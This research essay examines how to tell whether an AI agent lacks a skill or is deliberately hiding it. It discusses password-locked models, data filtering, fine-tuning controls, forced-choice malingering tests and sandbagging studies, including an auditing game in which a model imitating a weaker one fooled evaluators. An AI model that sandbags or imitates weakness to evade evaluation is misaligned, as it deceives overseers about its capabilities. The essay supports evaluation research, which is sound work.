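The method is therefore most useful when an agent performs on one task and withholds its skill on another. Suppose a trading agent will monopolise the railways in a board game but won't corner the copper market. Experimenters could look for a direction that separates playing the game to win from declining to do so, then apply it to the copper task. This might fail because the agent could have different reasons for holding back in each case. Le and colleagues found that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each produced sandbagging along a different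 direction. A direction taken from models instructed to sandbag recovered about 0% of the withheld performance in models with a fine-tuned lock. When they did not use the password on the harmless subject either, they recovered only about 28% on the other subject.

Some hidden skills are also hard to recover by either grafting or fine-tuning. Le and colleagues gave a password-locked model a defence called circuit-breaking, which diverts the model's internal activity whenever it runs without the password. With the password, the model's accuracy stayed within four percentage points of the best it could do, so the skill was intact. But fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap, and grafting made performance slightly worse. So an agent that doesn't improve after a little training may still have the skill.

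### Models that never learned

We also need to know what happens when the skill really is missing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to dangerous biology. The models had the same design, and each trained on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed between 8% and 9.5% of the documents at each stage of training.

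The filtered models knew much less about the removed subject, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models differed most clearly from password-locked models under further training. They substantially resisted fine-tuning on relevant text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models whose knowledge developers had tried to suppress after training. In earlier work, a few hundred steps or fewer undid such suppression.

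So fine-tuning usually recovers what a model was trained to withhold quickly, but takes much longer to teach a model something it never learned. We can't compare the numbers directly with those of Greenblatt and colleagues, who used different tasks and models, but the contrast is large. Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training data. Success after that much fine-tuning could have counted as evidence of a latent ability by the Codex definition's standard of "much less data", even in a model that had never read about the subject.

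Ignorance of facts is also only one kind of inability. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. A trading agent that knows nothing about cornering markets might similarly do well with access to a library. Greenblatt and colleagues would not say that such an agent already had the ability. They say that a model has a capability if it demonstrates it under a "reasonable" prompt, and that a prompt isn't reasonable if it effectively provides the capability, as a French–English dictionary would in a test of translating single words. This is a smaller version of the Codex circle, though it is easier to check a prompt for the answers than to check what a trained network learned.

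### Ending refusals and adding skill

Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models whose parameters anyone can download, OpenAI tested how dangerous the larger one could become if a skilled and well-funded attacker fine-tuned it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The tests covered the original model, a version that no longer refused requests, and versions with further training in biology or cybersecurity. The difference between the original and the version that didn't refuse shows how much ability refusals had hidden, and any further gain shows how much the extra training added.

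In biology, scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. On one set of questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it passed a rough benchmark for human experts. Someone who saw only those two scores could easily have mistaken the end of refusals for new knowledge. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to ending refusals and to using a web browser, which supplies information the model may lack.

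The original model never refused a cybersecurity task in the tests, so training had no refusals to remove. Training it on 264 practice challenges improved its results on professional-level ones only slightly, within the margin of error. Many of the remaining failures had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. It had already been trained extensively in such general skills, and a little more training in one field didn't fix these weaknesses.

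The fine-tuned versions scored below o3, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2025, overall. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either field. OpenAI rates a model's capability as High if it considers that the model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

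An attacker might be able to go further than these results show. Wallace and colleagues note that their training sets were fairly small and that returning to the earlier stage of training with more text about the subject might have added more. A claim that a model stayed below o3 after fine-tuning should therefore include the amount of training, as should a claim that a model could do a task after fine-tuning.

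They also found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a model of similar general ability, even though its developers had roughly halved some of the biology data in its original training and the other model had received the full amount. Halving the data on a subject is evidently not enough to produce a comparison model that lacks knowledge of it. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to remove all of the relevant text.

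### Training an ignorant control alongside the agent

We can test whether fine-tuning uncovers an ability or adds one without assuming the answer. We train the agent that declines power and a control on the same data, then compare how fast they improve. The control should resemble the agent in design, size and general training, but its developers should have removed everything about how to corner a market.

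Here are the scores of Agents B and C again, next to two possible results for the control:

| Successes in 100 rounds | Agent B | Agent C | A slow control | A fast control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On instruction | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| After light fine-tuning | 4 | 70 | 6 | 66 |
| After heavy fine-tuning | 88 | 90 | 87 | 89 |

If the control learns slowly, light fine-tuning doesn't teach an unskilled agent to corner a market. Agent C must then have had most of the skill before fine-tuning, and it probably failed earlier because it didn't try or didn't understand the instruction. Agent B improved at the same pace as the control, which suggests that it started with just as little skill.

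If the control learns quickly, the task is easy to learn and we learn very little from Agent C's 70 successes. Agent B's result is then puzzling, because it learned more slowly than the control, which started without the ability. Agent B may be a poor learner in general, or something may be interfering with its training, as circuit-breaking did.

A more precise comparison counts training examples. Let n(s) be the number of examples an agent needs to reach a success rate s. The agent's head start is:

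H(s) = n_control(s) / n_agent(s)

Suppose the slow control needs 4,000 examples to reach 70%, Agent C needs 50 and Agent B needs 3,800. Agent C's head start is 4,000/50, or 80, and Agent B's is 4,000/3,800, or about 1.05. A large head start is good evidence that the agent already had most of what the task requires, while one near 1 gives us no reason to think it had the skill.

The criterion isn't circular, because we can count the training examples without deciding whether they uncover a skill or add one. Both sides should agree on the data, the control and the success rate before training begins.

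### What the comparison assumes

The control has to be as good a learner as the agent. If it were a worse network, it would need more examples for everything, and we would wrongly credit the agent with a hidden skill. Experimenters can check this by teaching both something unrelated, such as an unfamiliar card game. If the agent learns the game twice as fast, a head start of 2 in the copper market is not evidence of a hidden skill.

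The comparison also assumes that aversion doesn't slow the agent down much. Agent C may have needed some of its 50 examples to overcome its reluctance, which the control didn't have. This hardly matters when the agent needs so few examples. But suppose another agent has the full skill and an aversion that takes 4,000 examples to overcome. Its head start would be 1, and we would wrongly conclude that it lacked the skill.

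To correct for this, experimenters could give the control the same aversion. If the numbers of examples add up, the control would now need 8,000, with 4,000 to overcome the aversion and 4,000 to learn the skill. The agent would still need 4,000, and the difference of 4,000 would be the training it could skip because it already had the skill.

In practice, it would be hard to match the aversion exactly. An agent can't reliably decline to corner a market unless it knows what cornering a market is, so the control would have to learn something about the subject we wanted to keep from it. Developers could describe only the result to avoid, such as holding more than 30% of the supply, and leave out the methods, so that the control would know what power is without knowing how to gain it.

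A second control that certainly has the skill would help. Agent A corners the market when asked, so experimenters could password-lock a copy of it and measure how quickly the copy recovers the skill without the password. If Agent C improves at about the same rate as the locked copy and much faster than the control that lacks the skill, the case for a hidden skill is strong. If its rate falls between theirs, the result is harder to interpret, because Greenblatt and colleagues found that the method of hiding a skill affects how quickly it returns.

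None of this rules out an agent that resists the training itself. Such an agent might keep failing on purpose while it trains and so look like a slow learner.

Filtering out writing about how people gain power would also be hard in practice. O'Brien and colleagues could filter out much of one branch of biology because it has a fairly distinctive vocabulary, but writing about gaining power runs through history, economics, law and fiction. A filter that caught most of it might remove much of what a useful agent needs to know. Filtering out a narrow skill, such as cornering commodity markets, would be more realistic, but the conclusion would apply only to that skill. Even then, training a large model from scratch just to serve as a control would be very expensive.

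### Where the criterion stays vague

A head start may come from a related skill rather than the one we are testing. A violinist learns the viola much faster than a beginner does, but that doesn't show she could already play it. Agent C may have become good at predicting prices and tracking its market share through years of keeping that share low, and light fine-tuning may have taught it to use those skills for a new purpose.

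Experimenters can reduce this doubt by leaving parts of the task out of the training data. They could train Agent C and the control only on copper markets with passive rivals, continuing with the control until it matched Agent C there, and then test both on wheat markets where rivals fight back. If Agent C handled these rivals well and the control didn't, Agent C must have got that part of its skill from somewhere other than the fine-tuning. Experimenters could also train both agents on clumsy attempts that usually fail. These would encourage an agent to try without teaching it much, so if Agent C began to succeed regularly and the control didn't, the skill would probably be Agent C's own.

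Still, no number separates an agent that has a skill from one that is well prepared to learn it. Head starts of 80 and 1.05 are easy to interpret, but an agent with a head start of 3 could have already had about two thirds of what it needed, or it could have known everything and had a stubborn aversion. The head start also depends on the success rate we choose, because an agent might reach 20% almost at once and then take as long as the control to reach 90%.

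Someone worried about theft can mostly ignore this problem. If thieves need only 50 examples to make Agent C corner markets, it matters little to their victims whether those examples uncovered a skill or completed one. But a developer who wants to know whether a prohibition on power made an agent less skilled needs the comparison, and a head start of 3 would not settle the question.

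## What a failed test shows when the agent may be underperforming on purpose

An agent that sandbags (fails on purpose) both before and during training could look just like an ignorant control. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, distinguish sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds, because a sandbagging model has the capability and withholds it only in some contexts.

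An agent averse to power might underperform on purpose for two reasons when experimenters tell it to corner the copper market. It may object to the task, either because it can't tell that the market is simulated or because its goal rules out simulated power too. It may also object to what a high score would lead to. An owner who learned that the agent could corner a market might order it to corner a real one, so looking incompetent would help the agent stay out of power. If the agent is also honest, it will refuse openly instead of underperforming.

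Deliberate failure isn't a sign of aversion to power, because an agent that wanted power might also hide its skill to avoid closer supervision.

### Why a failure counts for less than a success

Repeated success proves that an agent is able, but an agent that fails may be able too. Suppose we test 200 agents, of which 100 are able and 100 are not. All the unable agents fail, and so do 30 of the able ones. Able agents then account for 30 of the 130 failures, so an agent that has failed still has a 23% chance of being able.

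In general, let p be the probability before the test that the agent is able, and let f be the chance that an able agent fails. If unable agents always fail:

P(able | fails) = p·f / (p·f + 1 − p)

With p = 0.5 and f = 0.3, this is 0.15/0.65, or 23%. The result depends heavily on f:

| Chance that an able agent fails | Chance that an agent which failed is able |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 30% | 23% |
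| 90% | 47% |
| 100% | 50% |

In the last row, every able agent sandbags and the test is useless.

Repeating the test helps only if able agents fail by chance. If each able agent has an independent 30% chance of failing each time, 9 of the 100 will fail twice, so the probability that an agent is able falls to 9/109, or about 8%, after two failures. But if the same 30 agents sandbag every time, the probability is still 23% after 200 failures. To learn more, experimenters have to change something that affects whether the agent holds back.

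Sandbagging resembles a fink, which removes a disposition when it is tested, as a safety device cuts the current when someone touches a live wire. Anthropic warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises a situation as an evaluation, in which case the test changes the result. Strictly speaking, the test removes the agent's willingness to try but not its skill, so the fink acts on the willingness and only masks the skill.

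### When wrong answers reveal a skill

Some failures are too consistent to come from ignorance. In *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, Tsuji (2023) describes a theft suspect in Japan who seemed to be exaggerating an intellectual disability. He answered "I do not know" even to single-digit sums. Tsuji laid out two small sets of coins and asked him which was worth more. He chose two 10-yen coins and a 50-yen coin over a 100-yen coin, and went on to choose the wrong set more than ten times in a row.

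Someone guessing would have a (1/2)¹⁰ chance, or about 0.1%, of being wrong ten times in a row. To be wrong every time, the suspect had to work out the right answer and avoid it. Tsuji concluded that the suspect could add three-digit numbers.

Psychologists use the same reasoning to detect feigned memory loss. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes the Test of Memory Malingering, in which a person sees 50 line drawings and then has to pick each one out of a pair. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half of them right, and a score significantly below that suggests feigning. On a test with 100 pairs, someone who is guessing has about a 0.2% chance of getting 35 or fewer right.

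We could give a power-averse trading agent 100 pairs of possible purchases and ask which one in each pair would bring a buyer closer to controlling the copper market. Guessing would get about 50 right, so if the agent chose correctly only 30 times, we should conclude that it could tell the purchases apart. Even if it had misread the question and was picking the safer purchases, it would need the same knowledge to do that. The low score would not show that the agent could corner the market, because recognising the better of two purchases is much easier than finding a good one among thousands.

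A score near 50% is much less informative than one well below it. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that laboratory studies of these tests catch 40% to 60% of people who feign and correctly classify about 95% of those who don't. Suppose a test catches 50% of those who feign and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't, and half the people who take it are feigning. The probability that someone who scores below chance is feigning is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. For someone who doesn't score below chance, the probability is still 34%.

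Most of those who escape detection give a mixture of right and wrong answers. Orthey and colleagues looked for other signs of feigning in 73 students who pretended to be red–green colour-blind in this way. On each of 100 trials, a student saw a red square and a green square and had to pick the green one. People who try to produce a random sequence usually switch between two options about 60% of the time instead of 50%, so the researchers counted switches between right and wrong answers. This count distinguished feigners from simulated guessers better than chance in one version of the test but not in the other.

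The second version varied how faint the colours were, which makes no difference to someone who can't tell red from green. About 28% of the students showed a significant link between faintness and accuracy, compared with 5% of the simulated guessers. So the pattern of answers can reveal feigning that the total score doesn't, though most of the feigners here showed no such link.

An agent that imitates a weaker one is even harder to catch. Suppose a weak trader knows the answers to 20 of our 100 questions and guesses the rest. It will average 60 right answers, and so will a skilled agent that answers as the weak trader would. A score of 60 isn't suspicious. If the imitation is perfect, both agents are equally likely to give any particular set of answers, so the answers can't change our estimate of which one we have.

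### Small models told to do badly

Language models may not avoid right answers the way Tsuji's suspect did. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform on ten-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 10%. Each of the four subjects had 500 questions. No model scored below chance in any subject.

Two of the models, Qwen and Phi, mostly did not follow the instruction to do badly. The third, Llama-3-8B, did score lower, but mainly because it answered E or F 58% of the time, whatever the question. On physics questions where the right answer was E, the instruction raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points.

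Cacioli also told the models to pick the answer they thought least likely to be correct. Qwen's results in economics show how much the wording mattered:

| Instruction | Qwen's accuracy in economics |
|---|---|
| Answer the question | 54.6% |
| Deliberately underperform | 54.8% |
| Pick the least likely answer | 2.4% |

Qwen could recognise right answers well enough to avoid nearly all of them, but it didn't do so when told to underperform. A score below chance is therefore strong evidence that a model knows the answers, but a score at or above chance is only weak evidence that it is trying.

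Cacioli suggests watching for sudden changes in which answer positions a model chooses, which would have exposed Llama immediately. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), argues that such a pattern could remain visible even if the model's accuracy looked like a weaker model's. This would help only if the sandbagging left such a pattern.

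### Models with something to lose from a high score

In Cacioli's study, the models were told to do badly. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for covert pursuit of their own goals, found in 2024 that some leading models underperformed to avoid the consequences of a high score, without being told to do badly. The tests were artificial, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarises the study as showing what several models could do when strongly nudged to pursue a goal.

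Results for later models are mixed. In April 2025, Apollo Research found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini still sandbagged when this furthered their goals. In September 2025, it found evidence of sandbagging in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with strong awareness of being evaluated. By March 2026, it reported low rates of sandbagging for GPT-5.4 Thinking, comparable to those of the two models before it.

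Low rates may mean that models have stopped sandbagging, or that they have become better at recognising tests for it. In May 2026, Apollo Research reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. In a study published in July, Apollo also raised the possibility that visible misbehaviour is declining in general only because models are getting better at doing what they believe their grader rewards.

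A model that intends to fail a test may still pass it. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models with no training in deception underperformed in response to cues about an evaluation's consequences. But on programming tasks, they wrote in their reasoning that they would sandbag and then produced correct code. The paper suggests that having to write code that runs made it harder to act on the intention. We can't count on this in a market, where an agent can make a bad purchase as easily as a good one.

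*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to measure the effect of consequences directly. A model learns that its goal is to help as many users as possible, and that a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation would lead to changes that prevented it from doing so. It then answers questions with and without a note saying that it has already answered 10 correctly and that models with more than 10 correct answers will have a capability removed.

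A wrong answer counts as sandbagging only if another language model reads the whole transcript, including the reasoning, and judges the error deliberate. This keeps honest mistakes out of the count, but it will miss any deliberate error that leaves no trace in the transcript. Comparing success rates in the two conditions could help detect those errors. If a model got 60 of 100 questions right without the note and 35 with it, the note probably caused the difference, even if the reasoning showed no sign of sandbagging.

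### An auditing game

Evaluators normally don't know which models are hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well a team could find out. A red team prepared models, and a blue team had to say which of them were sandbagging and on which tasks. The practice game had five models, and the final game had five more.

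The sandbaggers were password-locked, so the red team could prove they had the skill. Each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one task. The benign models did not underperform on purpose, but some were given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. The blue team could also study a weaker model that it knew to be benign.

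In the practice game, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused no benign models. The final game was much harder. These are the probabilities that the blue team gave for each model's being a sandbagger:

| Model | What it was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
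| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity, but could not train them. After 160 hours, it was right only about Oak, and it wrongly concluded that Cedar was the one model fit for release. The rules rewarded confident predictions, so the blue team probably exaggerated its confidence, but it still ranked Cedar as the least suspicious of the five.

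Cedar was hard to catch because its red team had trained it to imitate an actual weaker model. One question asked for the number of musical instruments in a list that included five trombones and four chairs. Cedar correctly answered 11 when given its password, but without it, Cedar left out the chairs, counted the trombones as one instrument and answered 8, the kind of mistake a weak model makes.

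Suspicion can easily be mistaken, as it was with Yew. Yew was a copy of the weaker model, which the blue team already knew to be benign, with extra layers added that did nothing. The blue team expected Yew to be more capable than the weaker model, so it found Yew's failures suspicious.

Prompting misled the blue team because better prompts also raised the scores of benign models. Yew gained more than Cedar, and even prompts that seemed unrelated to the task sometimes helped a benign model. An improvement after a new prompt proves that the model can do better than it did at first, but it doesn't show that the model was holding back on purpose.

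### What training recovered

In the second phase, the blue team could train the models. It repeatedly trained a copy of the suspect model on a single correct solution from a stronger model, then measured how much the copy's scores rose on other problems of the same type. Cedar improved so much that the blue team changed its mind about it. The team also judged Maple benign, but it now wrongly believed that Oak was benign too, so it was right about two of the five models.

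The blue team had run out of time to train Oak on hacking challenges. When the researchers trained it on a single demonstration after the game, its score rose by about 35 points. So training on the right task brought out the hidden performance of both sandbaggers. Training Oak on other tasks or to stop refusing harmful requests didn't improve its hacking.

Training also raised the scores of models that hid nothing. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. Training clearly gave most models the ability to win at noughts and crosses. They became nearly perfect because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration.

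Even when a model really is sandbagging, the size of its improvement may not show how much ability it was hiding. Oak's password raised its score on hacking challenges by only 13 points, while the demonstration raised it by 35. Either the password didn't bring out everything Oak could do, or the demonstration taught it something new.

After training on one programming solution, the model known to be benign scored 10 points higher on a set of reasoning problems. So improvement that spreads from one subject to another, as Greenblatt and colleagues saw in unlocked models, isn't enough by itself to show that a model was hiding a skill.

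Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the task being tested rather than rely on detecting sandbagging first. This makes sense for developers who want to know how dangerous a model could become, because it addresses both deliberate and accidental underperformance. It is less useful for finding out whether a power-averse agent already had the skill, since an agent that was hiding the skill and one that lacked it may both improve with training.

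They also warn against treating the results as detection rates, because the study used only ten models and one blue team, both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same original model, and the tasks had clear right answers. Some of the more promising results, including Oak's improvement, came after everyone knew which models were sandbagging.

### Signs of sandbagging inside a model

Since an imitator's answers may look innocent, evaluators have reason to examine how it produces them. The blue team used probes, which are simple programs trained to tell honest statements from dishonest ones using a model's internal activity. The probes gave Cedar high scores for dishonesty on many tasks. But Baobab's double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the correct warning about Cedar.

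Niyigaba and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. They gave four models the same 400 questions under two prompts, one asking for correct answers and the other giving them an incentive to answer wrongly. For each prompt, they linked pairs of heads whose activity varied together across the questions and kept the strongest quarter of the links. They also sorted the heads into groups that were closely linked under the prompt asking for correct answers.

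Under the sandbagging prompt, heads had fewer links within their own groups in all 16 comparisons, which covered four models and four ways of forming the groups. The drop was small, between 0.31 and 1.66 percentage points of a head's possible links, but rewording the honest prompt never changed the figure by more than 0.24 points.

Niyigaba and colleagues then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. In every comparison, this recovered more of the suppressed accuracy than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did on average, and it reduced honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. As with reference-grafting, the change was the same for every question, so it can't have supplied the answers.

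Training small adjustments to these heads on correct demonstrations recovered much more. For a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, accuracy on general-knowledge questions rose from about 24% to 71%. The method also worked on several models trained to hide a skill, including password-locked ones. However, it is again unclear how much the demonstrations added.

The study doesn't establish that the loss of links causes sandbagging. It also compares only honest and sandbagging behaviour in models that know many of the answers. To use the links as a test, we would need to know whether they differ between a sandbagging model and one that is trying but doesn't know the answers, because evaluators find those two hard to tell apart.

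### Artificial sandbaggers and agents with their own reasons

Most of the sandbaggers in these experiments held back because they were told or trained to, whereas a power-averse agent might hold back because it had worked out what a high score would lead to. Taylor and colleagues suggest that their models may have acquired a reflex instead of a strategy, and may not have understood that they were underperforming.

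This difference could make a real sandbagger easier to detect. An agent that has to decide when to fail may work out some of that decision in writing, where evaluators can read it. Cedar didn't need to reason about sandbagging because its training had already determined when and how it would underperform. Probes might also work better on an agent that clearly understood it was deceiving someone.

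But a real sandbagger's full ability could be harder to elicit. One demonstration was enough to remove a trained reflex, but an agent with a reason to fail may still have that reason afterward. It might also perform well in training and hold back elsewhere. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* concludes that training and deployment should look the same to the model. It adds that short, single-step tasks offer few chances for subtle sabotage. Cornering a market takes many steps, and a trader could fail on purpose at any of them.

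When an agent has reasons for underperforming, experimenters can also vary what it believes about its situation. If our trading agent fails only because it fears that its owner will use its skill, it should do better when it believes that nobody will act on the result. Experimenters could then detect the sandbagging by comparing the two conditions, as in the design of *Propensities Please*. But if the agent objects to gaining power under any circumstances, it will hold back in both conditions, and the comparison will show no difference.

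A failure after training should reassure us more about some kinds of agent than others. Suppose again that half the agents are able. If training gets all but 1% of the able agents to perform, an agent that still fails has about a 1% chance of being able. If 30% of the able agents resist the training, the chance is 23%, the same as without training. The auditing game gives some support to the lower figure for agents with a trained reflex, but provides no estimate for agents that hold back for reasons of their own.
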